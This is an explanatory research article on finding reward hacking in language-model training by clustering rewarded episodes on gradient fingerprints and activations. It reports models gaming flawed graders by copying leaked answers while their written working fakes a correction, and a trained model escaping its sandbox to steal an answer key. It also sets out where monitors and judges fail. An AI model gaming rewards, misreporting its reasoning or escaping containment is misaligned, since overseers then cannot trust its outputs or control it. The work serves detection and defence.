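# Clustering training episodes by internal mechanism to find a minority gaming strategy

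## The problem: two ways of earning reward in the same training data

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward, and the prompt, response and reward together make up an episode. In mathematics and programming, the scoring program usually does a simple check, such as whether the final answer matches a stored one or whether the code passes some tests.

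Such checks have flaws, and a model can earn reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task as its designers meant (the intended solution). Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking, or gaming. A single training run can contain many episodes of both kinds with identical rewards. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earned the reward, so developers want to know which rewarded episodes came from gaming. One way to find out is to record part of the model's internal computation in each rewarded episode, have an algorithm group the episodes without using labels, and look for the group that contains the gaming episodes.

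### A maths problem with its answer attached

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, placed the correct answer in front of each of about 24,000 maths problems, where it looks like a problem ID. In one prompt, "24." comes before a question about how many of the triangles formed by three vertices of a cube are irregular, and the right answer is 24. They also instructed the model to solve the problem by itself, without cheating. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

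A model can earn a reward of 1 on the cube problem in two ways. It can count the triangles formed by the cube's eight vertices. There are 56, of which 24 lie flat on a face and have two equal sides, eight are equilateral, and 24 have three different sides. Or it can read the "problem ID" and repeat it as its answer.

The model that Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained on these prompts copied the leaked answer. Without the leak, it subtracted the eight equilateral triangles from 56 but not the triangles on the faces, and answered 48. With the leak, its chain of thought (its written working) reached a wrong figure and then switched to 24 at the end, as if correcting a mistake. The chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of how the model found its answer, which is the main reason to look inside the model.

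The same researchers distinguish the proxy reward, $\hat{R}$, which is the score that training uses, from the true reward, $R$, which also requires complete and sound reasoning and which developers usually cannot compute. Gaming means that $\hat{R}$ is high and $R$ is low. To label individual episodes, they use a counterfactual test in which they put a wrong number in front of the question and check whether the model still answers 24. If it does, it can solve the problem, and if it doesn't, its original success depended on the leak. The test takes little effort and is fairly convincing, but only someone who already suspects the problem ID can run it.

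Loopholes in coding tasks have the same structure, and *SimHack* (2026) writes it out as a formula. The reward in its two test environments is

$$r = 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the full tests or passes a weaker check}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Because of the "or", a program that solves the problem and a program that merely satisfies the weaker check both earn 3.5. In one environment the model can write its own test function, which the weaker check then runs. In the other, the weaker check covers only the examples printed in the problem statement, and here an awkward case turns up: an honest but incomplete algorithm may happen to fit those examples. *SimHack* files such a program under "other", since it neither solves the problem nor games the check. Rewarded episodes do not always fall into two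 neat piles.

Copying and counting differ in mechanism, the internal computation by which the model arrives at the rewarded output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known video game case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, not to seek the coin. As long as the coin stays there, nobody can tell from the score which of the two the agent has learned.

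In a language model, the mechanism is spread over a very large number of arithmetic operations, so researchers represent each episode with a list of numbers called an internal record. The record may contain activations (the values passing through the network as it produces the response), gradients (the direction in which training would move the model's parameters to make that response more likely) or attributions (estimates of how much each internal part contributed to the output).

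### The diamond and the cameras

The idea of judging a good-looking result by its internal cause goes back to work on a different problem, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which is how to get a model to reveal what it internally represents as true. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

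Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it might predict the same picture because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. Since the pictures match, telling the two cases apart requires other evidence.

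The proposed method starts from a dataset in which the diamond always appears safe because it is safe. Researchers look for an explanation, called the normal reason, of how the model's parameters produce the prediction "diamond on camera" across those cases. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, they check whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction. Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest on input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ its average over the clean dataset. For a new input $x^*$, researchers ask how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons explain and how much needs a new one. Suppose the normal reason depends on light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation fails and researchers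 flag the case.

This is mechanistic anomaly detection. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, compared it with factory inspection in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory that doesn't know what a bad widget looks like can still discard any that measure several standard deviations from the average, provided the average widget is good. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same method to a model's reasoning. It should flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual.

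ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. It also recognised that an unfamiliar reason isn't necessarily a bad one. If no training case includes a robbery, a clever new defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. The whole scheme also depends on having a clean dataset. Xu told Filan that he was assuming one, and that people could argue about whether the assumption was reasonable.

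### When the reference data already contain gaming

The assumption looks hard to defend for reward hacking during training, because the episodes come from the model itself as it learns, in environments whose flaws nobody has fully listed. If 30 of every 100 rewarded episodes on the leaked-answer problems come from copying, any explanation that covers all 100 has to include copying as one of the ways the model reaches correct answers. The next copied answer then fits that explanation and raises no alarm.

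If developers assembled a separate reference set of episodes known to contain no gaming, they would have to trade off breadth against cleanliness. A set diverse enough to represent what the model does in training would probably include some misbehaviour, perhaps in forms too small to notice. Developers could check a narrow set line by line, but it would leave out most honest behaviour, and everything missing from it would then look anomalous.

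In one recent case that supports this doubt, a well-resourced developer had flawed training environments despite having review systems in place. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic found in spring 2026 that it was creating training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze changes for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10% had some problem, though that figure includes configuration errors and so is not a rate of gaming. Human reviewers had also earlier dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

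Mistakes here can have serious consequences. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The model learned to game them, and in simulated security tests it later broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key.

The model from before reinforcement learning can substitute for a clean set and is easier to obtain. Wang, Joshi and colleagues use it as their baseline, assuming it does not yet game. They note that a model that can already exploit a hint when it sees one would spoil the baseline. Training also changes a model's internals for many reasons, so when comparing internal records, a difference from the earlier model is not in itself a sign of gaming.

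Gaming can also make up most of the training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, reused the leaked-answer problems and found that the share of gaming reached 92% by training step 20. In data like that, the model usually earns reward by copying the leaked answer, so a search for anomalies would be more likely to find the rare episodes in which it did the maths.

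### Grouping the rewarded episodes

Without a clean set, a new episode can't be compared with a trusted standard, but episodes can still be compared with one another. The proposal is to keep only the rewarded episodes, take an internal record from each, and run a clustering algorithm, which groups items by similarity without using labels. If copying and counting leave different records, they should fall into different groups, and gaming should be the smaller group if it is still the less common route. Keeping only rewarded episodes holds the outcome fixed, so the groups don't simply separate success from failure.

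Clustering episodes by mechanism is appealing partly because it seems not to need a model of value, meaning an account of the task's purpose precise enough to judge each episode. Rewards are stand-ins for what the task is meant to achieve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests for working code. Gaming is possible because a model can earn the reward without achieving the aim. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, notes that when the reward is a match on the final answer, the training objective does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by guessing and checking.

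A detector that compared each episode with the true objective would have to measure what the reward failed to capture, so anyone who had one could have used it as the reward. Experimenters sometimes have the true objective because they built the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small testbed for reward hacking, computes a true reward, withholds it from training and uses it only to measure how far the model has drifted. Developers training on thousands of messier tasks rarely have a true reward. Clustering appears to offer a way around this, because noticing that a model succeeds in two different ways takes less knowledge than deciding which way is right.

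For the proposal to work, four things have to hold.

1. Both routes occur, and often enough to form groups. This is not guaranteed. Of eight off-the-shelf models in *Countdown-Code*, only two learned to exploit the flaw during reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that two open models from OpenAI did not pick up gaming when they knew of the loopholes only from earlier training documents, yet learned it in most runs when the prompt described the loopholes and asked them not to use them. An algorithm told to find two groups will return two groups even where every episode is honest.

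2. The two routes leave different internal traces. Wang, Pham and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, and for pure copying against pure counting it is plausible. The cube problem shows why it may be less tidy in practice, since the model did some counting, got a wrong figure and then took the leaked number, all in one response. There is also a deeper worry, that a model which always does whatever scores best is acting for its usual reason in both cases.

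3. The difference between the routes stands out among all the other differences. Episodes vary in topic, length and difficulty, and each of these probably affects the internal record too. A clustering algorithm has no information about which difference matters, so it may well put geometry in one group and algebra in the other, with copied and solved answers mixed together in both.

4. Something tells which group is gaming. The algorithm returns groups without names. Size is the cheapest clue, and ARC's own allowance for a small share of bad reasons in the training data leans on it in a similar way, but it is an assumption about numbers and holds only while gaming stays below half of the rewarded episodes. At a gaming share of 92%, a rule that picks the smaller group would pick out the honest solutions. The alternative is for a person, or another model, to read a few episodes from each group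 and decide. Whoever does this needs some idea of what solving the problem properly looks like, and so part of the model of value comes back in, though for a handful of episodes instead of all of them.

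## The procedure run once from start to finish: gradient fingerprints

The most direct test of this proposal is the gradient-fingerprint study by Wang, Pham and colleagues. They computed gradients for a model's responses, used them to sort the responses into two groups without labels, and used a stronger language model to identify the honest group. They then retrained the model on the responses the method kept. They tested small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on three tasks: the maths problems with leaked answers, coding problems that allow the same trick, and multiple-choice logic questions that a model can get right by luck.

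### From a response to 1,024 numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, its hidden state, and each of the model's layers updates it. Taking gradients in every layer is slow, so the researchers first look for the layers that change the hidden states most. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$\bar{s}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\cos\left(h_{i,t}^{(\ell-1)},\, h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

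where $h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ in episode $i$ after layer $\ell$, $T_i$ is the number of tokens and $N$ the number of episodes. The cosine equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge, so a low average marks a layer that changes a lot. They keep the five layers with the lowest averages. This choice needs no information about which episodes are gaming.

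Selecting layers improved accuracy as well as speed. Wang, Pham and colleagues measure detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of episodes the detector picks that belong to the target class) with recall (the share of episodes in that class that it finds). On the logic task, selecting layers raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.83 at training step 5 and from 0.72 to 0.77 at step 25. It also cut the running time from about 10 minutes to under 3. The study reports these times per episode. If that unit is right, processing the 440 maths test problems one after another would take about 20 hours with layer selection.

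Next, the researchers attach small adapters to the attention matrices. Attention moves information between tokens, so it is a natural place to look for signs of copying from the top of the prompt. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$, up to a constant factor on $BA$. The product has rank 32, so the adapter has far fewer adjustable numbers than $W$. The gradient is taken only with respect to the adapters' parameters, written $\phi$.

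For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the loss is large when the model assigns the response a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The fingerprint $v$ is the gradient of this loss after compression and rescaling:

$$g = \nabla_{\phi}\,\mathcal{L}(x,y), \qquad v = \frac{\Pi^{\top} g}{\lVert \Pi^{\top} g\rVert}$$

$\Pi$ is a random matrix that reduces the gradient to 1,024 numbers. This roughly preserves the angles between vectors, with a typical error in the cosine of about 0.03 at this size.

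Dividing the vector by its length normalises it, leaving only its direction. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used gradient similarity to choose training data and found that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients when the loss is an average over tokens. Comparisons of raw gradients therefore favoured short responses, and normalising the gradients corrected for this.

### What the gradient measures

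Training moves a model's parameters a small step against the gradient. Suppose the model trains on episode $z$ with step size $\eta$. The loss on another episode $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(z')_{\text{after}} - \mathcal{L}(z')_{\text{before}} \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(z), \nabla\mathcal{L}(z')\rangle$$

Training on one response makes the other more likely if their gradients point the same way, and makes almost no difference to it if they are at right angles. Two episodes have similar fingerprints when training on either would change the model in similar ways. The hope is that training on a copied answer mostly strengthens copying, and that training on a worked-out answer mostly strengthens working the problem out.

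*LESSER* (2026), another method for selecting training data, breaks the gradient at the model's output layer into a sum over tokens:

$$g = \sum_t \alpha_t\, r_t\, h_t^{\top}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $r_t$ is the prediction error (the gap between the probabilities the model gave and the token that came next) and $\alpha_t$ is a weight. Gradients in the adapters have a similar form, except that the error signal is backpropagated from the output. So a gradient combines the model's internal state with information about its prediction errors, whereas a record of hidden states contains only the internal state.

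A token that the model predicted with near certainty adds almost nothing to the sum. If the model reliably copies the leaked number, the final "24" in the cube problem may well be such a token. Most of the fingerprint would then come from less certain tokens in the written working, so the method may be detecting how a copying model writes its working more than the copying itself.

### Two groups and a judge

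The researchers sort the fingerprints with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, set to find two groups. It starts with two centres, assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. The quantity it tries to minimise is

$$\sum_i \min_{k\in\{1,2\}} \lVert v_i - \mu_k\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres. Because every fingerprint has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, and the algorithm is in effect grouping them by direction.

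To name the groups, GPT-5.3 reads the 16 episodes nearest each centre and marks each one as hacking, not hacking or unclear. The group with the larger share of "not hacking" verdicts becomes the honest group. GPT-5.3's instructions don't describe the loophole, but they do include checking whether the response reasons validly and whether it uses information from outside the question.

Each episode's distances to the two centres then give it a score. An episode much closer to the honest centre than to the other is a confident case, and one about midway between them is uncertain. The judge reads only 32 episodes, whatever the batch size.

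### Three tasks and how the labels were made

The researchers needed true labels to check the groups, though the clustering never used them. For maths, they used the problems with the answer placed in front, and for code, they used programming problems with a full solution in the prompt. Wang, Joshi and colleagues, who designed both set-ups, found it hard to disguise a whole program as something innocent, so the coding prompt shows the solution openly. The prompt instructs the model not to use the solution, and to say that it is cheating if it does.

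Both tasks get their labels from the counterfactual test with a wrong hint, so the labels reflect whether the model depended on the leak, which is close to the mechanism but not identical to it. A model that could have solved the problem but copied the answer anyway will probably pass, and its episode counts as honest. Conversely, a misleading hint may cause a model to fail a problem that it could have solved without any hint. Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe the wrong hint as a stricter test than removing the hint.

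For testing, Wang, Pham and colleagues kept only problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in four attempts. That left 440 maths problems and 271 coding problems, all of which could be solved honestly.

The logic task, AR-LSAT, comes from the analytical reasoning section of the US law school admission test. The prompt contains no leak, but the questions are multiple choice, so faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer. A wrong hint can't test for that, so GPT-5 checked each response against eight criteria, including whether it applied the rules soundly and covered the necessary cases. Any material error made the response count as gaming. This definition is broad, since it includes honest attempts that contain one error and reach the right answer by luck. The logic results are therefore evidence about detecting bad reasoning more than about detecting a loophole.

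### How well the groups matched the labels

The study compares gradient fingerprints with two other detectors. A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads the written working and decides whether it looks like gaming. The truncation method, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues call TRACE, cuts the working off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately at each one, and averages the reward across them. A model that is copying can give the right answer almost from the start, so a high average suggests gaming. The threshold for a high average is the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

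Wang, Pham and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 25% over these detectors across the tasks. On logic, their F1 was 0.83 at steps 5 and 10, against around 0.60 for truncation. Multiple choice is difficult for truncation, though. Wang, Joshi and colleagues had already observed that models rely less on their written working when they can guess from a list of answers, so an early correct answer is weaker evidence of gaming.

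The comparison with the monitor is also somewhat uneven. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models, with 72 billion parameters for maths and logic and 32 billion for code, while the judge that named the groups was GPT-5.3, given the same instructions. Wang, Pham and colleagues call their monitor a representative baseline, not the best that prompting could do. They didn't use GPT-5 as a monitor because having it read every response would cost much more. The results therefore support clustering as a way to learn more from a few expensive readings, but they don't show whether it beats a strong model that reads every response.

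On maths, the researchers also separately clustered the hidden states from the same five layers and text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise what a text is about. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of gradient fingerprints | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Clusters of hidden states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
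| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Gradients did best at all three checkpoints, although they collapsed at the last one, step 20, when gaming had taken over.

However, the F1 scores need a baseline, such as a rule that labels every episode honest. The study calls the honest group the positive one, so F1 probably measures how well a method finds honest episodes. If so, this rule has perfect recall and an F1 of $2h/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the honest share. Working backwards from the F1 scores and the make-up of the two groups gives an $h$ of roughly 0.61, 0.58 and 0.40 at the three checkpoints, so the rule would score about 0.76, 0.73 and 0.57. On this rough calculation, the gradient clusters beat it by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10.

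That margin is thin at the first two checkpoints, but the groups still differed. At step 5, 80% of the episodes in the honest group passed the counterfactual test, against 36% in the other group. Someone filtering training data needs that separation, and a rule that labels everything honest can't provide it. The text embeddings did little better than a coin flip, which would score about 0.55, 0.54 and 0.44.

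The last row of the table is surprising, because that classifier had labels to learn from and still did worse than the clusters. Wang, Pham and colleagues' conclusion that a linear classifier can't detect this behaviour seems too strong. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter coding model. The classifiers ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem about 97% of the time. They were trained on 133,009 labelled examples and a different kind of gaming, so the result may not carry over to leaked maths answers. But it suggests that the weak classifier did poorly because of its training or the task, and not because hidden states generally lack the information.

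### What else could have separated the groups

A good match with the labels could have come from something that merely tends to accompany gaming, such as response length. The researchers compared the average numbers of characters, words and sentences in gaming and honest responses and found only small differences. On maths, gaming responses averaged 1,538 characters at step 5, against 1,461 for honest ones. At step 10 the gaming responses were shorter, averaging 1,417 characters against 1,496. Gradient size did not clearly separate the two groups either, and normalising the gradients removes differences in size anyway.

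These checks make length an unlikely explanation, but the maths comparison at step 10 may not use the same mixture of episodes as the detection scores. It covers 69 gaming and 325 honest responses, a lower gaming share than at step 5, even though gaming rose during training. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how they built the dataset.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. A model tends to depend on the leak when it can't solve the problem, so the counterfactual test will label hard problems as gaming more often than easy ones. An algorithm that sorted problems into hard and easy would match those labels fairly well without detecting any copying.

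To avoid this kind of confusion, Jiang and colleagues compare gaming and honest attempts at the same problem, so that a detector gets no credit for recognising which problems are easy to game. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen gaming episode scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In one test they trained a small text model, CodeBERT, to spot successful exploits. Its AUC was 0.93 when they pooled all the problems, but only 0.74 when they compared attempts at the same problem. Three problems accounted for 80% of the successful exploits in that test, so recognising those three would have raised the pooled AUC considerably.

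Wang, Pham and colleagues report no same-problem comparison for gradient fingerprints, which is probably the most important missing control. They could run one with existing methods by sampling many responses to each problem, keeping the problems where the model sometimes copies and sometimes solves, and checking whether the groups still divide the responses correctly. But they would need a label that can differ between two responses to the same problem, and testing whether the model can solve the problem at all does not obviously provide one.

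Xia and colleagues found that gradient similarity picked out examples that used similar reasoning and skills, while other methods often matched examples on language or topic. Gradients could therefore help separate copying from counting if the model uses different skills for them. But the model may also use different skills to count triangles and solve equations, so gradients could separate episodes by task as well.

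The choice of clustering algorithm mattered less, within limits. On maths at step 10, k-means with two groups scored 0.75. A Gaussian mixture, which models each group as a cloud of points with its own spread, scored 0.76 with four groups. Agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest items, scored 0.75, also with four. (The study's text gives two groups as the best setting for the Gaussian mixture, but its results table gives four.) Wang, Pham and colleagues chose k-means for simplicity, since the best setting varied from step to step.

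Some alternatives were clearly worse. K-means fell to 0.72 with three groups and 0.63 with four, while HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and determines the number of groups automatically, scored 0.57. The researchers therefore needed a suitable algorithm and number of groups, and they could identify these because they had labels. Someone with unlabelled training data would have to choose without that check.

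The logic task shows how k-means can be set to the wrong number of groups. Wang, Pham and colleagues plotted the fingerprints with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. They saw roughly two groups at step 10 and a third by step 25. K-means was still dividing the fingerprints into two, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77. The researchers attribute the drop to this mismatch, and they take the third group as a sign that fingerprints contain more information than whether a response is gaming. Both readings are plausible, but t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between points, so the plot alone is weak evidence of a distinct third mechanism.

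### The judge against the counterfactual test

Naming the groups worked by the most important measure, because at every checkpoint reported for maths and code, the group the judge preferred also did better on the counterfactual test.

The actual percentages agree less well, especially on code. On code, across five checkpoints, the judge rated 94% to 100% of the episodes it read from the better group as honest, while the counterfactual test gave 55% to 59% for that group. For the worse group, the judge gave 0% to 16% and the test gave 9% to 10%. The two were much closer on maths. At steps 5, 10 and 15, the judge rated 84%, 75% and 77% of its sample from the better group as honest, while the test gave 80%, 82% and 75%.

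The judge's figures and the test's almost certainly cover different episodes, although Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the judge overestimating honesty. The judge read 16 episodes per group, and the researchers averaged the results of clustering with four random seeds. With 16 episodes, each run must give a multiple of 6.25%, and an average of four runs must be a multiple of about 1.56%. The judge's figures fit this pattern, but test figures such as 59.1% don't. The test figures also vary too little between runs. One has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but changing a single episode in a single run would produce 2.7. The test figures must come from many more episodes, presumably the whole group.

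There are therefore at least two possible reasons for the gap on code. The judge may have been fooled by convincing explanations of copied programs, which is quite likely given that Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that their own monitor scored below 0.1 on this kind of task. Or the 16 episodes nearest the centre may be more honest than the rest of the group, in which case the judge could be right about those episodes but its result would be misleading for the whole group. Running the counterfactual test on the same 16 episodes would distinguish the two. The test's strictness may also add to the gap, since a wrong program in the prompt can cause a capable model to fail.

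Whichever explanation is right, more than 40% of the episodes in the "honest" code group failed the test. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have thought the group was almost entirely clean.

### Retraining on the episodes that passed

Wang, Pham and colleagues then used the method to repair a model. They stopped reinforcement learning before gaming had taken over, at step 10 for maths and step 20 for code. From that checkpoint they sampled responses to the whole training set, discarded those with wrong final answers, and used the fingerprints to select a subset of the rest. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the responses in this subset. For comparison, they did the same with subsets chosen by truncation and at random.

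The table below gives accuracy as a percentage. For maths and code, this is accuracy under the counterfactual test, so copying gets no credit. Logic has no leak to remove, so its figures are ordinary test accuracy and still include lucky guesses.

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before retraining | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
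| Retrained on random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Retrained on truncation's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Retrained on fingerprint selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Trained with no loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

Selecting by fingerprint gave the best repaired model on all three tasks. On maths, it closed a little over a third of the gap between the starting checkpoint and a model trained without the loophole, while random selection closed less than a tenth. Consistent with this, fingerprints also selected better maths data, with 88% of the chosen responses passing the counterfactual test, compared with 71% of those chosen by truncation.

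Code is perhaps the more informative case, because retraining on a poor selection made the model worse than before. Only fingerprint selection improved it. Fingerprint selection also made the model rely less on the leak: accuracy with the solution in the prompt fell from 49.5% to 32.8%, whereas it rose to 54.6% with random selection and 67.2% with truncation. So a group that is far from clean can still be useful for training, as long as it is cleaner than the alternatives.

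Some of the margins are small. If the maths accuracies come from the 440 test problems, the lead over truncation is about nine problems and the lead over random selection is about 22. On logic, with 230 test questions, the lead over truncation is about seven. The study reports a single figure for each method, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the ranking on any one task could be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain why the same method came first on all three tasks.

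The repair also depended on stopping at a good moment. The researchers could choose steps 10 and 20 because they had tracked gaming with counterfactual tests throughout training. A developer who didn't know about the loophole wouldn't have those measurements, and on maths the window for stopping was short.

### Larger models and unplanted loopholes

All of these results come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. A larger model might separate copying from solving more clearly in its internals, or it might mix them more, and there is little basis for predicting which. It would also solve more of the problems without copying, which would change the proportions of copied and solved episodes being clustered. Running time is also a concern, since it is already long for models of this size.

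The leaks in maths and code are also planted, and they are simple, since the model either uses the text at the top of the prompt or doesn't. Loopholes that developers fail to notice may involve several steps, such as finding a file and then editing a test. Different episodes may also exploit different flaws, in which case there is no obvious reason for all the gaming episodes to fall into one group. The logic task comes closer to a natural flaw, because its loophole arises from the answer format, but gaming is defined most loosely there.

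Real training data would also mix tasks that have loopholes with tasks that don't. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested truncation on such a mix. They put leaked answers into about 25% of their maths data, all of it from the olympiad portion, and F1 still rose above 0.8 once the model had learned to copy. The same test would be harder for gradient clustering. Olympiad problems differ from the rest in style and difficulty as well as in having the leak, and a gradient can reflect all of these differences, whereas truncation measures only how early the answer becomes available.

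## Choosing what to record from each episode

A clustering algorithm can only find differences that the internal record contains, so the choice of record largely determines what counts as a different mechanism. In the leaked-answer experiments, gradients were better than hidden states at separating copying from solving. There are several other options, but most have had little or no testing on gaming.

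### Where the trace has to stop

The scoring program computes the reward outside the model, so researchers can trace only the computation that produced the rewarded output, such as the answer "24" or a program that passed its tests.

This makes little difference for the leaked maths answers, because the loophole is in the prompt and a trace that starts at the answer can lead back to it. Wang, Pham and colleagues list loopholes in the grader as a separate kind, but did not test gradient fingerprints on them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues built such cases for their truncation method, with the loophole in the reward model instead of the prompt.

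Suppose a grader accepts any response that contains the right number, and the model ends its response with a list of ten candidates. A trace can show how the model came to write the list, but not that the list was rewarded because of a careless text match, which is a fact about the grader. A model that lists candidates because it is unsure may differ internally from one that does so because training has rewarded lists, though perhaps not by much. When a grader accepts an honest mistake, the internal record is that of an honest attempt. No choice of what to record will group that episode with the gaming ones, even though training will reinforce the mistake.

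Developers can partly close this gap by recording the grader as well. If it is ordinary software, they can log which of its conditions the response met. With the reward formula in *SimHack*, the log would show whether a program passed the full tests or only the weaker check. If the grader is a neural network, they can examine its internal features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) does this with a reward model for maths, looking for features that behave differently on steps that are wrong but highly rewarded. However, someone has to label which steps are wrong, and clustering was supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

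Inside the model being trained, there are five main candidates for the record.

| Record | What it contains | Main cost | Two episodes match when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations | The model's internal state, averaged over the response | Little beyond storage | The model was in similar states on average |
| Sparse features | The same state, rewritten as a short list of active concepts | Training a second network for each layer | Similar concepts were active |
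| Attributions | The estimated contribution of each internal part to the answer | One backward pass per answer | The same parts contributed |
| Circuits and attribution graphs | The paths along which the parts contributed | From a single run of the model to a whole replacement model | The same paths carried the contribution |
| Influence | The estimated effect of earlier training episodes on this one | Gradients for all the earlier episodes | The same earlier episodes taught the behaviour |

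### Activations and sparse features

The simplest record takes the activations from one layer $\ell$ and averages them over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Averaging activations over all the tokens in an episode dilutes any signal that appears at only a few of them. If copying changes the activations at 4 tokens out of 400, the average moves by only a hundredth of that change. The subject of the problem affects nearly every token, so averaging barely dilutes its effect.

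Activations also show information that the model has but doesn't use. The leaked number is in the prompt, so the model probably represents it in every episode, even when it solves the problem honestly.

Sparse autoencoders make activations easier to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from the list:

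$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

A sparse autoencoder's training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. Many of the resulting features correspond to things a person can name, such as a topic or a style of writing. This could help with naming the groups, since a person could see which features separate them. But an active "ID number" feature would not show that the model had used the ID.

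In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for reward hacking in sparse features. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Falcon, Llama and Qwen) on mixtures of two datasets, one of ordinary instructions and answers and the other of responses that exploit the grading of everyday tasks. Reward-hacking examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of each mixture.

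Their monitor reads the last four layers. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, it converts the activations to sparse features and compresses them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. A linear classifier then gives a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ of hacking. The score for a response is the average over its tokens $\mathcal{T}$ and the layers $\mathcal{L}$:

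$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}$$

A score of 0.5 or more counts as hacking. The researchers trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% models, so all four mixtures were new to it. Its average score rose with the share of hacking data in all three model families, although it levelled off for Qwen. They also compared its classifications of individual responses with those of GPT-4o, which read the text. The F1 scores were as follows.

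| Hacking share of the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

These numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret. The 0% models score exactly 1.0, which can't be an ordinary F1 for hacking if those models never hack. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report what share of the responses GPT-4o labelled as hacking, so readers can't tell how well a rule that flags everything would have scored. Some scores are identical to three decimals, such as Falcon's 0.868 at both 10% and 90%, possibly because the test set is small.

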